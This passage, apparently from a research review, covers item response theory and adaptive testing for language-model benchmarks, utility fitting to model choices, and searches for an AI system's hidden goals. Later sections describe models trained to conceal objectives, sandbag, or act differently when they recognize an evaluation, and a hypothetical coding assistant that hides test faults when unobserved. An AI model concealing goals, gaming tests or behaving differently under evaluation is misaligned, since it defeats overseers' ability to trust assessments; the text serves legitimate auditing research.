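Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. They estimated a and b for each question from the answers of 102 language models on a public leaderboard. To test a new model, they keep a and b fixed and estimate only θ.

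After each answer, the program updates θ and asks the unused question with the highest Fisher information, a²P(1 − P). Once the uncertainty about θ is small, the expected information gain is roughly half the Fisher information times the variance of θ, so ADO would pick the same question. For a model with θ = 0, a question with a = 1 and b = 0 has Fisher information of 0.25. A question with the same a but b = 3 has only 0.045, because the model will almost certainly get it wrong.

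Hofmann and colleagues tested six language models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check validity, they used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The table gives the average error in the predicted rank.

| Questions | Random, scored by percent correct | Random, scored by θ | Adaptive, scored by θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
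| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The percentage correct on the full benchmarks predicted ranks with an error of 9.1, and fifty adaptive questions did slightly better. But with 100 questions, most of the improvement over random sampling came from the scoring. Adaptive selection mainly made the scores steadier from one point in training to the next, reducing the measure of fluctuation from 17.8 to 6.1 with 100 questions. Steady scores could still be wrong, so the prediction of ranks on a different benchmark is the stronger evidence.

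The program also selected fewer mislabeled questions. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. If the answer key is wrong, strong models do no better than weak ones, so the question gets a low value of a and the program rarely selects it.

Later papers extend the approach. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks, and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) adapts the method to answers with continuous scores. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) uses both a model's answers to competition mathematics problems and the length of its written reasoning. Its efficiency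 test treats the ability estimated from all the questions as the "true" ability, so the test can show that a short test reproduces the result of a long one, but not that the ability scale is right.

### Three assumptions that may fail

The formula implies that a stronger model is more likely to answer any given question correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can instead differ systematically in which questions they tend to answer correctly.

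Hofmann and colleagues found an example when they tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks. During training, the language model Amber-6.7B got worse at TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully about common misconceptions. But its estimated ability on the single scale rose, because the fit emphasized the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. They therefore gave each benchmark its own scale. Adding more scales within a benchmark did not consistently improve the fit.

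Suppose, for example, a test has ten questions. Four follow the general trend and have a = 2, while six go against it and get a = 0.2 because the method does not allow a negative a. Early in training, a model answers one of the four and five of the six correctly. Later it answers three of the four and one of the six correctly. Its accuracy falls from 60 to 40 percent, but the estimate of θ rises because it depends on the correct answers weighted by a, and that total goes from 3.0 to 6.2. An adaptive program could miss the decline completely. At the best-matched difficulty, a question with a = 2 has 100 times the Fisher information of one with a = 0.2, so the program would rarely select the six questions that reveal the decline.

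The second assumption is that difficulties estimated from older models still apply to newer ones. Questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all received the same maximum difficulty. The program would soon give these questions to a much stronger model, but their difficulty estimates would not show which were harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly, but they do not measure how quickly old estimates become inaccurate.

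A question's difficulty can also change with the language it is asked in. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. With the two-parameter formula, rank correlations between languages averaged only 0.48 on a mathematics benchmark and 0.47 on MMLU. A program that relied on difficulties estimated in English would often choose questions poorly in another language.

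Finally, the formula treats a model's answers as independent given its ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this can be a problem even though a language model has no memory of earlier questions. For example, several questions might require the same skill, so a model that lacks it will tend to miss them all. If questions came in groups of five and answers within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score would be 2.2 times what the formula gives. A program that stops at a chosen precision would then stop after fewer than half the questions it needs.

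### When one scale is too simple

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens when the response formula is too simple. The paper studies an AI agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 287 earlier runs to estimate the properties of the questions, and 287 later runs to check how well a short test could estimate the full benchmark's pass rate.

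One adaptive test used the Rasch model, which has a single ability scale and gives every question the same discrimination. The other used several ability scales and let questions differ in how much they depend on each scale. A third method used a fixed set of questions, spread evenly from easy to hard. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Questions | Random | Fixed set | Adaptive, one scale | Adaptive, several scales |
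|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 8.10 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 20 | 7.22 | 6.37 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.37 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With up to 75 questions, the one-scale adaptive test did worse than random sampling. This resembles active learning bias, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the single scale, because the better adaptive test also allowed for differences in discrimination. Both adaptive tests also used their formulas to predict answers to unasked questions, whereas random sampling reported the pass rate.

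She and Lin used the Rasch model to rank the questions in the fixed set by difficulty, and this set beat random sampling at every length. The estimated difficulties were therefore useful, so the problem must lie in which questions the adaptive test chose, how it extrapolated from them, or both. A test based on the Rasch model tends to select questions that the agent should pass about half the time. But the agent's results on some of these questions may be close to random and reveal little about its performance on other questions. The model can't be used to identify such questions because it gives every question the same discrimination.

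The one-scale test did better with more questions, probably because it had already asked the uncertain ones. The remaining questions were easy to predict because the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed them. This works as long as the agent keeps its old abilities. If an update broke a skill the agent had always had, the program would be slow to ask the questions that could reveal the loss. She and Lin acknowledge that their measures don't directly assess whether a short test catches such regressions.

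The adaptive test with several scales was the most accurate, but the fixed sets went into use because they were simpler to run and let runs be compared directly on the same questions. A more elaborate way of scoring the fixed sets, using question difficulties from the original agent, also beat random sampling at 11 of 12 test lengths on five other families of agents. She and Lin did not test whether the adaptive methods also transfer to other families. They advise developers to recalibrate after major changes and to run the full benchmark periodically to check the short test's error.

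### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

A benchmark question has a correct answer, but a question about preferences does not. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each version ten times. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x²:

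P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two outcomes with equal average utilities each have a 50 percent chance.

Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the program tests only some of them. It starts with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, then fits the model. Next, it selects a batch of new pairs whose outcomes have similar average utilities and have appeared in few comparisons. It tests these, refits the model and repeats. This rule of thumb does not calculate expected information gain. Mazeika and colleagues state that it gives more accurate predictions of choices than random selection with the same number of questions, but the appendix that describes the procedure gives no figures for this.

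The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models, and the largest models' preferences formed cycles (x over y, y over z, but z over x) less than 1 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on four topics. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic. This accuracy measures how well the utilities fit in absolute terms, as well as allowing comparison between candidates.

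A single ranking can therefore predict most of a model's stated choices, but it may not describe a goal that guides the model's behavior. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behavior.

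### Two discount curves

Mazeika and colleagues also compared exponential and hyperbolic discounting. They asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the delayed amount at which each would be indifferent. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely but the exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit was generally better for more capable models.

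This comparison used a fixed grid of questions, so adaptive selection could not have distorted it. But it tested only two candidate formulas, while the 2016 experiments with people compared six and found no overall winner. Suppose a language model follows the constant sensitivity formula, with a share e^(−0.2√t) of the value left after t months. If both candidate curves match it at 12 months, the average error at delays of 1, 6, 12, 24, 36 and 60 months is 0.05 for the hyperbolic curve and 0.12 for the exponential curve, so the hyperbolic curve would win even though both are wrong. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded language models without consistent discount curves from the main analysis, so the results provide little evidence about models that neither formula describes.

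### Wording, order and more than one ranking

Critics question whether these preferences are stable enough to measure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites research showing that language models' judgments change with the wording, the order of the options and the method of asking. It also cites Xu and colleagues, who found that language models acting as judges can have cyclical preferences, so their rankings depend on the baseline used for comparison.

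Mazeika and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and inserted questions into long software-engineering tasks. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were highly correlated across versions.

Utilities measured with two different wordings can correlate highly across hundreds of very different outcomes even if many similar outcomes switch order. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts every utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two wordings would be about 0.96. But if two outcomes differ by only 0.1 in utility, more than a third of wordings would reverse their order. The selection rule is designed to pick close pairs like these.

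Order effects are also strongest when a model values the two options about equally. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose whichever option was labeled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. For example, GPT-4o chose A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders also improved predictions of held-out choices.

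The same results could come from a real preference combined with a bias toward one label. Suppose a language model would choose x over y 69 percent of the time without any order effect. With a strong enough bias toward A, it might choose x 99 percent of the time when x is option A and 7 percent when it is option B. The average is 53 percent, so the fitted model would show near indifference instead of a moderate preference. Averaging would still improve the overall fit, because it removes most of the bias.

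*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* raises a deeper problem for the Thurstonian model, because one language model's answers may mix several rankings. If a language model ranked money above animals and animals above art in half of its answers, and reversed that ranking in the other half, every pair would split 50–50. A single utility scale would then show complete indifference, although each answer followed a definite ranking. More questions of the same kind would only make the estimate of indifference more precise.

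Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when they asked language models to estimate a person's preferences numerically rather than report their own. If the person would pay $50 for a chair and $30 for a lamp, for example, the model should estimate that $20 would make up for receiving the lamp instead of the chair. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize such answers.

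This is compatible with the accurate predictions of pairwise choices, because a model can rank outcomes consistently while judging the distances between them inconsistently. But some of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* depend on distances. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. With this formula, small errors in utility become large errors in exchange rates. If a were 0.3 for both goods, an error of 0.22 in one of the utilities would change the rate by a factor of about two. They dropped goods with an average squared error above 0.05, so an error of 0.22 is typical of a good that only just met the cutoff.

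### What nobody has tested yet

Research on expected information gain with language models has mostly had the model choose the questions, as in *BED-LLM* (2025), *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) and *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *BED-LLM* cites the 2010 ADO paper by Cavagnaro and colleagues.

No published experiment appears to have used ADO to compare rival explanations of a language model's behavior, whether or not the candidates included the true one. The closest evidence, She and Lin's comparison, concerns pass rates. The idea that ADO could confidently select a wrong explanation of a language model's choices is still an inference from theory, simulations and experiments with people.

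This would be easier to test on language models than on people, because a model can answer every question on the list. Fifty outcomes form 1,225 pairs, so asking about each pair ten times in each order would take 24,500 short answers. Researchers could then run an adaptive program on the recorded answers, without the best-fitting explanation among its candidates, and compare the program's conclusions with the complete data. She and Lin's recorded benchmark runs already allow this kind of comparison for pass rates.

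## Looking for an AI system's goal when it is not on the list

Training can give an AI system a goal that its developers did not intend, and a tester can look for that goal much as a psychologist uses ADO. The tester lists some possible goals, works out what a system with each goal would do in various situations, and tests the system where the predictions differ most. After each test, Bayes' rule moves probability toward the goals that predicted what the system did. The parts correspond closely:

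| In ADO | In a search for a system's goal |
|---|---|
| Candidate model | A possible goal, with a rule for how a system would pursue it |
| Parameters | The weights within a goal, such as speed against accuracy |
| Design | A test situation, such as a prompt or a simulated task |
| Response noise | Different behavior when the tester repeats the same situation |
| Prior | The tester's initial suspicions |
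| Target distribution | The situations the system will meet in real use |

To predict a system's actions from its goal, the tester also has to assume what the system believes and how reliably it picks the best action. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β·value), where the value is how well the action serves the goal. If β is 0, the system acts at random, and if β is very high, it almost always takes the best action. The delay discounting tests used the two-option version of this rule to turn values into choices.

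### A wrong goal that fits the tests

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding assistant aims to give users what they need or only to make their tests pass. In each task, one of the user's tests is faulty, so only an incorrect program can pass it. An assistant with the first goal should report the fault, and one with the second should write the incorrect program. The assistant's real goal, which is not on the tester's list, is to win the approval of whoever checks its work. The table gives the probability that the assistant reports the fault.

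| Situation | Listed goal: serve the user | Listed goal: pass the tests | Real goal: win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer will read the code | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Only the test results will be checked | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At even odds, a test in the first situation has an expected information gain of 0.368 nats, compared with 0.193 in the second. The first situation has the higher gain at any odds, so ADO uses it every time. In ten tests, the assistant typically reports the fault nine times, which makes the odds about 43 million to 1 that its goal is to serve the user. That goal also passes a check of absolute fit, since it predicted nine reports. But when nobody reads the code, the assistant will report only one fault in ten.

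Now suppose the tester adds ten tests in the second situation, and the assistant reports the fault once. The odds fall to about 660 to 1, still in favor of serving the user. But if that were the assistant's goal, it would be expected to report the fault eight times, and the chance of seeing one report or none would be about four in a million. The tester would then know that the list is missing something, but only by looking at the two situations separately.

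### Asking a designer about rewards

Most technical work on inferring goals is in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behavior to infer its reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) came close to ADO by choosing questions for their expected information gain about a reward function. The goal was to learn what a human designer wants from an AI system, rather than what the system is pursuing, but the calculation is the same.

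In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, sets up an assistant that buys airline tickets. She penalizes high prices and stopovers, and the assistant picks the right flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The program then gives her a choice between two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best one available, so naming her favorite would not have revealed that Alice dislikes overnight flights.

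Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers, who answered 20 questions either about flights, each described by 20 features, or about moving around a 10-by-10 grid. The program usually had a list of a million possible reward functions. They scored the method by regret, the amount of true reward a system loses in new environments when it plans with the inferred reward. When the true reward function was on the list, questions chosen to be informative led to much lower regret than random ones.

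In another experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program assumed that each feature contributed separately. It became nearly certain about the reward function but still had high regret. When its list included rewards with combinations, it did well, even though it asked only about rewards without them. The comparison doesn't separate the harm done by the wrong list from any harm done by the choice of questions. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the original method as starting from a given space of true rewards, so someone still has to supply that space.

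### Errors in the link between goals and actions

Even with the true goal on the list, a tester can infer the wrong one by misjudging how the system turns goals into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed which errors of this kind are harmless when data are unlimited. None are harmless for a method that assumes perfectly optimal behavior, but a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the right best actions if the observed agent takes its best action more often than any other. No standard method guarantees this if it assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong consequences of the agent's actions.

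These results treated an inferred reward as either right or wrong, so they did not show whether a small error in the assumptions could make it badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all ways of behaving identically. They proved that assuming a discount rate arbitrarily close to the true one can still produce an error of about 0.5, at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same holds for arbitrarily small mistakes about the consequences of actions.

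Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives an agent 900 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 when it leaves one step later. If an observer assumes that the agent multiplies rewards by 0.9 for every step of delay, the two amounts cancel out, so the observer can add them to any inferred reward function without changing the fit. But if the agent actually multiplies by 0.95, they amount to a 50-point penalty for entering the room, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

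Small errors about behavior can also lead to the opposite conclusion about preferences. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β of 1 that values option A 0.01 above option B chooses A 50.25 percent of the time, and one that values B 0.01 above A chooses A 49.75 percent of the time.

Both examples are worst cases. An observer has no reason to add the 900 and 1,000 points, and a sensible tester would report the second agent as nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate suggest that a smaller set of possible rewards might exclude such cases, but point out that it must still contain the true reward. Narrowing the set this way makes it more likely that the true goal is missing. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, which often did better than exponential discounting in the experiments with people.

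For AI systems, mistakes about consequences may be the most important. If a system deletes a file because it thinks the task is an exercise, a tester who assumes it believed the file was real will infer the wrong goal.

### Poor fit as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect that a person's objective is not on its list. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it along with the objective. If every listed objective explains the person's behavior badly, the estimate of β is low for all of them. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input, instead of learning the wrong objective from it.

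They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 possible objectives, which gave different weights to efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. For each objective, it considered nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, an objective that was not on the list, the robot assigned about equal probability to all 19 objectives and gave the most weight to the lowest values of β. An ordinary Bayesian method could not have shown that none of the listed objectives fit.

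The warning failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, so the robot was less confident when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

The coding assistant would produce the same pattern. Over the 20 tests, each listed goal predicts the assistant's behavior correctly 10 times, no better than chance. If the program estimates β from all 20, the odds stay even and the estimate falls to about zero, whereas the program with fixed noise reported odds of 660 to 1. But after only the ten tests that ADO would choose, the goal of serving the user is right nine times out of ten, so the estimate of β is high. The low estimate that warns of a missing goal depends on tests that ADO would not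 choose.

In a separate study, 12 participants pushed the moving arm to correct it. When a correction concerned something the robot's objectives did not include, the version that estimated β ended significantly closer to the desired behavior than one with a fixed β; otherwise, the two performed about equally well. Participants also felt that the version that estimated β made fewer changes they had not intended.

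Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β could mean either that the list of objectives is wrong or that the assumption of Boltzmann rationality is wrong. A longer list is also more likely to contain a wrong objective that explains the data well, so the robot needs more data from more varied situations to detect that the right objective is missing. Their tests covered only simple movements with a few features.

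### Audits of models with a planted behavior

Researchers have also trained language models to have a hidden behavior and asked others to find it. These audits resemble the simulations of ADO, because the organizers know the truth and the testers may not think of it. They go further because the testers question a real language model instead of a formula.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which the organizers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective. In another 2025 audit, testers who could only exchange text with the models could not identify which ones were deliberately performing below their ability.

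*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so that Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat each audit many times. They planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. Some of the behaviors resemble goals, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are more like habits, such as flattering users or inventing citations.

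The agent did not get a list of possible behaviors. It chatted with the model, chose its own questions, and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Results from preset scenarios | 30.9 percent |
| Many generated prompts, with the start of the model's reply already written | 51.6 percent |
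| Many generated prompts, with the model writing the user's side | 53.2 percent |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0 percent |

Going by these figures, if a tester used the agent's ten guesses as the candidates for an adaptive experiment, the list would omit the planted behavior 64.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 42 percent with the best tool. The hardest models to audit had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Auditing them succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time, on average across tools.

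The successful audits relied mostly on open exploration. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting. When it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent got the crucial test situation from this output rather than from a hypothesis it already had. It then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two versions of the model.

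Starting with a list of preset scenarios can both help and hinder an audit. The scenarios came from Petri, an automated auditing tool that expanded 106 written instructions into conversations, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. With summaries of the 50 most striking conversations, the agent identified a model that always defers to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it identified a model with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which other agents almost never raised.

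Agents also sometimes mistook an unfamiliar behavior for a familiar one. One model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agents interpreted it as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This resembles ADO assigning the evidence to the nearest candidate, except that an agent could have named the right behavior at any time. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one.

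The benchmark does not measure how confident the agent was in its wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviors planted by brief additional training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

### When the tester's guess is nearly right

An incomplete list of goals would be less dangerous if the test also responded when a listed goal was only close to the real one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes briefly training a model on examples that openly show a suspected behavior, while changing only a small share of the weights, often between 3 and 25 percent. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should learn to show it everywhere faster than a model that doesn't have it.

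Kane and colleagues first trained five models that, much like the coding assistant, misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting methods for drawing out hidden behavior could not distinguish these models from harmless ones, with 100 responses from each model to each method. Briefly training 5 percent of the weights distinguished all five. When they trained each model on each of the five behaviors, every model except the one that left tasks unfinished picked up its own behavior almost fully but not the others.

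They then tested seven behaviors from *AuditBench*, using examples related to the planted behavior but not identical to it. For a model that withheld information when users might harm animals, the examples steered dietary advice toward vegan food. The method still distinguished all seven models from the original, most clearly when it changed 10 to 20 percent of the weights it could train.

The method can therefore give a positive result even if the tester hasn't listed the exact behavior, so a positive result doesn't identify the behavior. A tester who concluded that the model's goal was to promote vegan food would be wrong, and might miss that it withholds information. The tester also needs permission to train the model, a suitable comparison and a guess related to the actual behavior. Kane and colleagues chose the seven models partly because their behavior was clear, and they did not compare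 the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Repeating tests and running out of them

Unlike psychologists, testers of AI systems can reset the system after each test, which avoids practice effects and fatigue, and can repeat the same situation as often as they like. If the coding assistant reports nine faults out of ten in one situation and one out of ten in another, repetition shows that its behavior is consistent within each situation. The low β for the listed goals must then come from something those goals leave out rather than from random behavior. The retention experiments of 2009 could not separate these two explanations.

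Because a model can be tested repeatedly, the tester can also easily check the inferred goal against randomly chosen situations. Ten extra questions would burden a patient who is already answering 20, but for a model they take only more computing time. *AuditBench* involved more than 11,600 audits. Researchers can also plant a goal in a model to check whether a method finds it, whereas they can't give a person a chosen forgetting curve.

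Random situations help less when the relevant ones are rare. A retention experiment has perhaps a hundred possible lags, and the 2013 gambling experiment had several thousand possible pairs. But someone testing a language model can write any prompt, and Kane and colleagues note that a small change in wording can change the response greatly. If one wording in a thousand triggers a hidden behavior, a hundred random wordings would all miss it about 90 percent of the time. Kane and colleagues cite a real example in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their own test prompts showed no sign of this, and only a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered it.

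The number of possible goals grows just as quickly. If a goal gives each of 20 features a low, medium or high weight, it can take about 3.5 billion forms, not counting goals that depend on combinations of features or on a feature outside the 20. A list of forgetting curves may also be incomplete, but researchers can use a century of data to limit how far recall could stray from a falling curve. Testers have no comparable record for the goals of a newly trained system.

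### Systems that recognize a test

A system may also behave differently because it recognizes that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models by applying a simple classifier to their internal activity. At the best layer, the classifier distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random test prompt above a random prompt from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The result shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it. The paper also notes that it is hard to state a single rate of recognition because some measures in developers' own reports cover what models represent and others cover what they express.

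The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another study, of open-weight reasoning models, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that is good at spotting tests does not necessarily act on what it notices, and that its control over this is a third ability, unrelated to the other two. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

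People in a memory experiment know they are being tested, but they have little reason to hide how fast they forget. An AI system with an unwanted goal might have a reason to hide it. Adaptive selection could make it easier for the system to recognize that it is being tested, because the situations that best distinguish two goals may be contrived and the program tends to repeat them.

Suppose the coding assistant recognizes four tests in five. When only the test results will be checked, it reports 95 percent of faults if it recognizes the test and 20 percent if it doesn't. Its overall rate in these tests is then 80 percent, which is what the goal of serving the user predicts. The probabilities, the estimate of β and a check of absolute fit would all look normal, but in real use the assistant would report only one fault in five. A comparison with randomly chosen tests would not reveal this,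 because they are still tests. The tester would need situations that the assistant cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to suppress its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment that suppressed this recognition. The researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.
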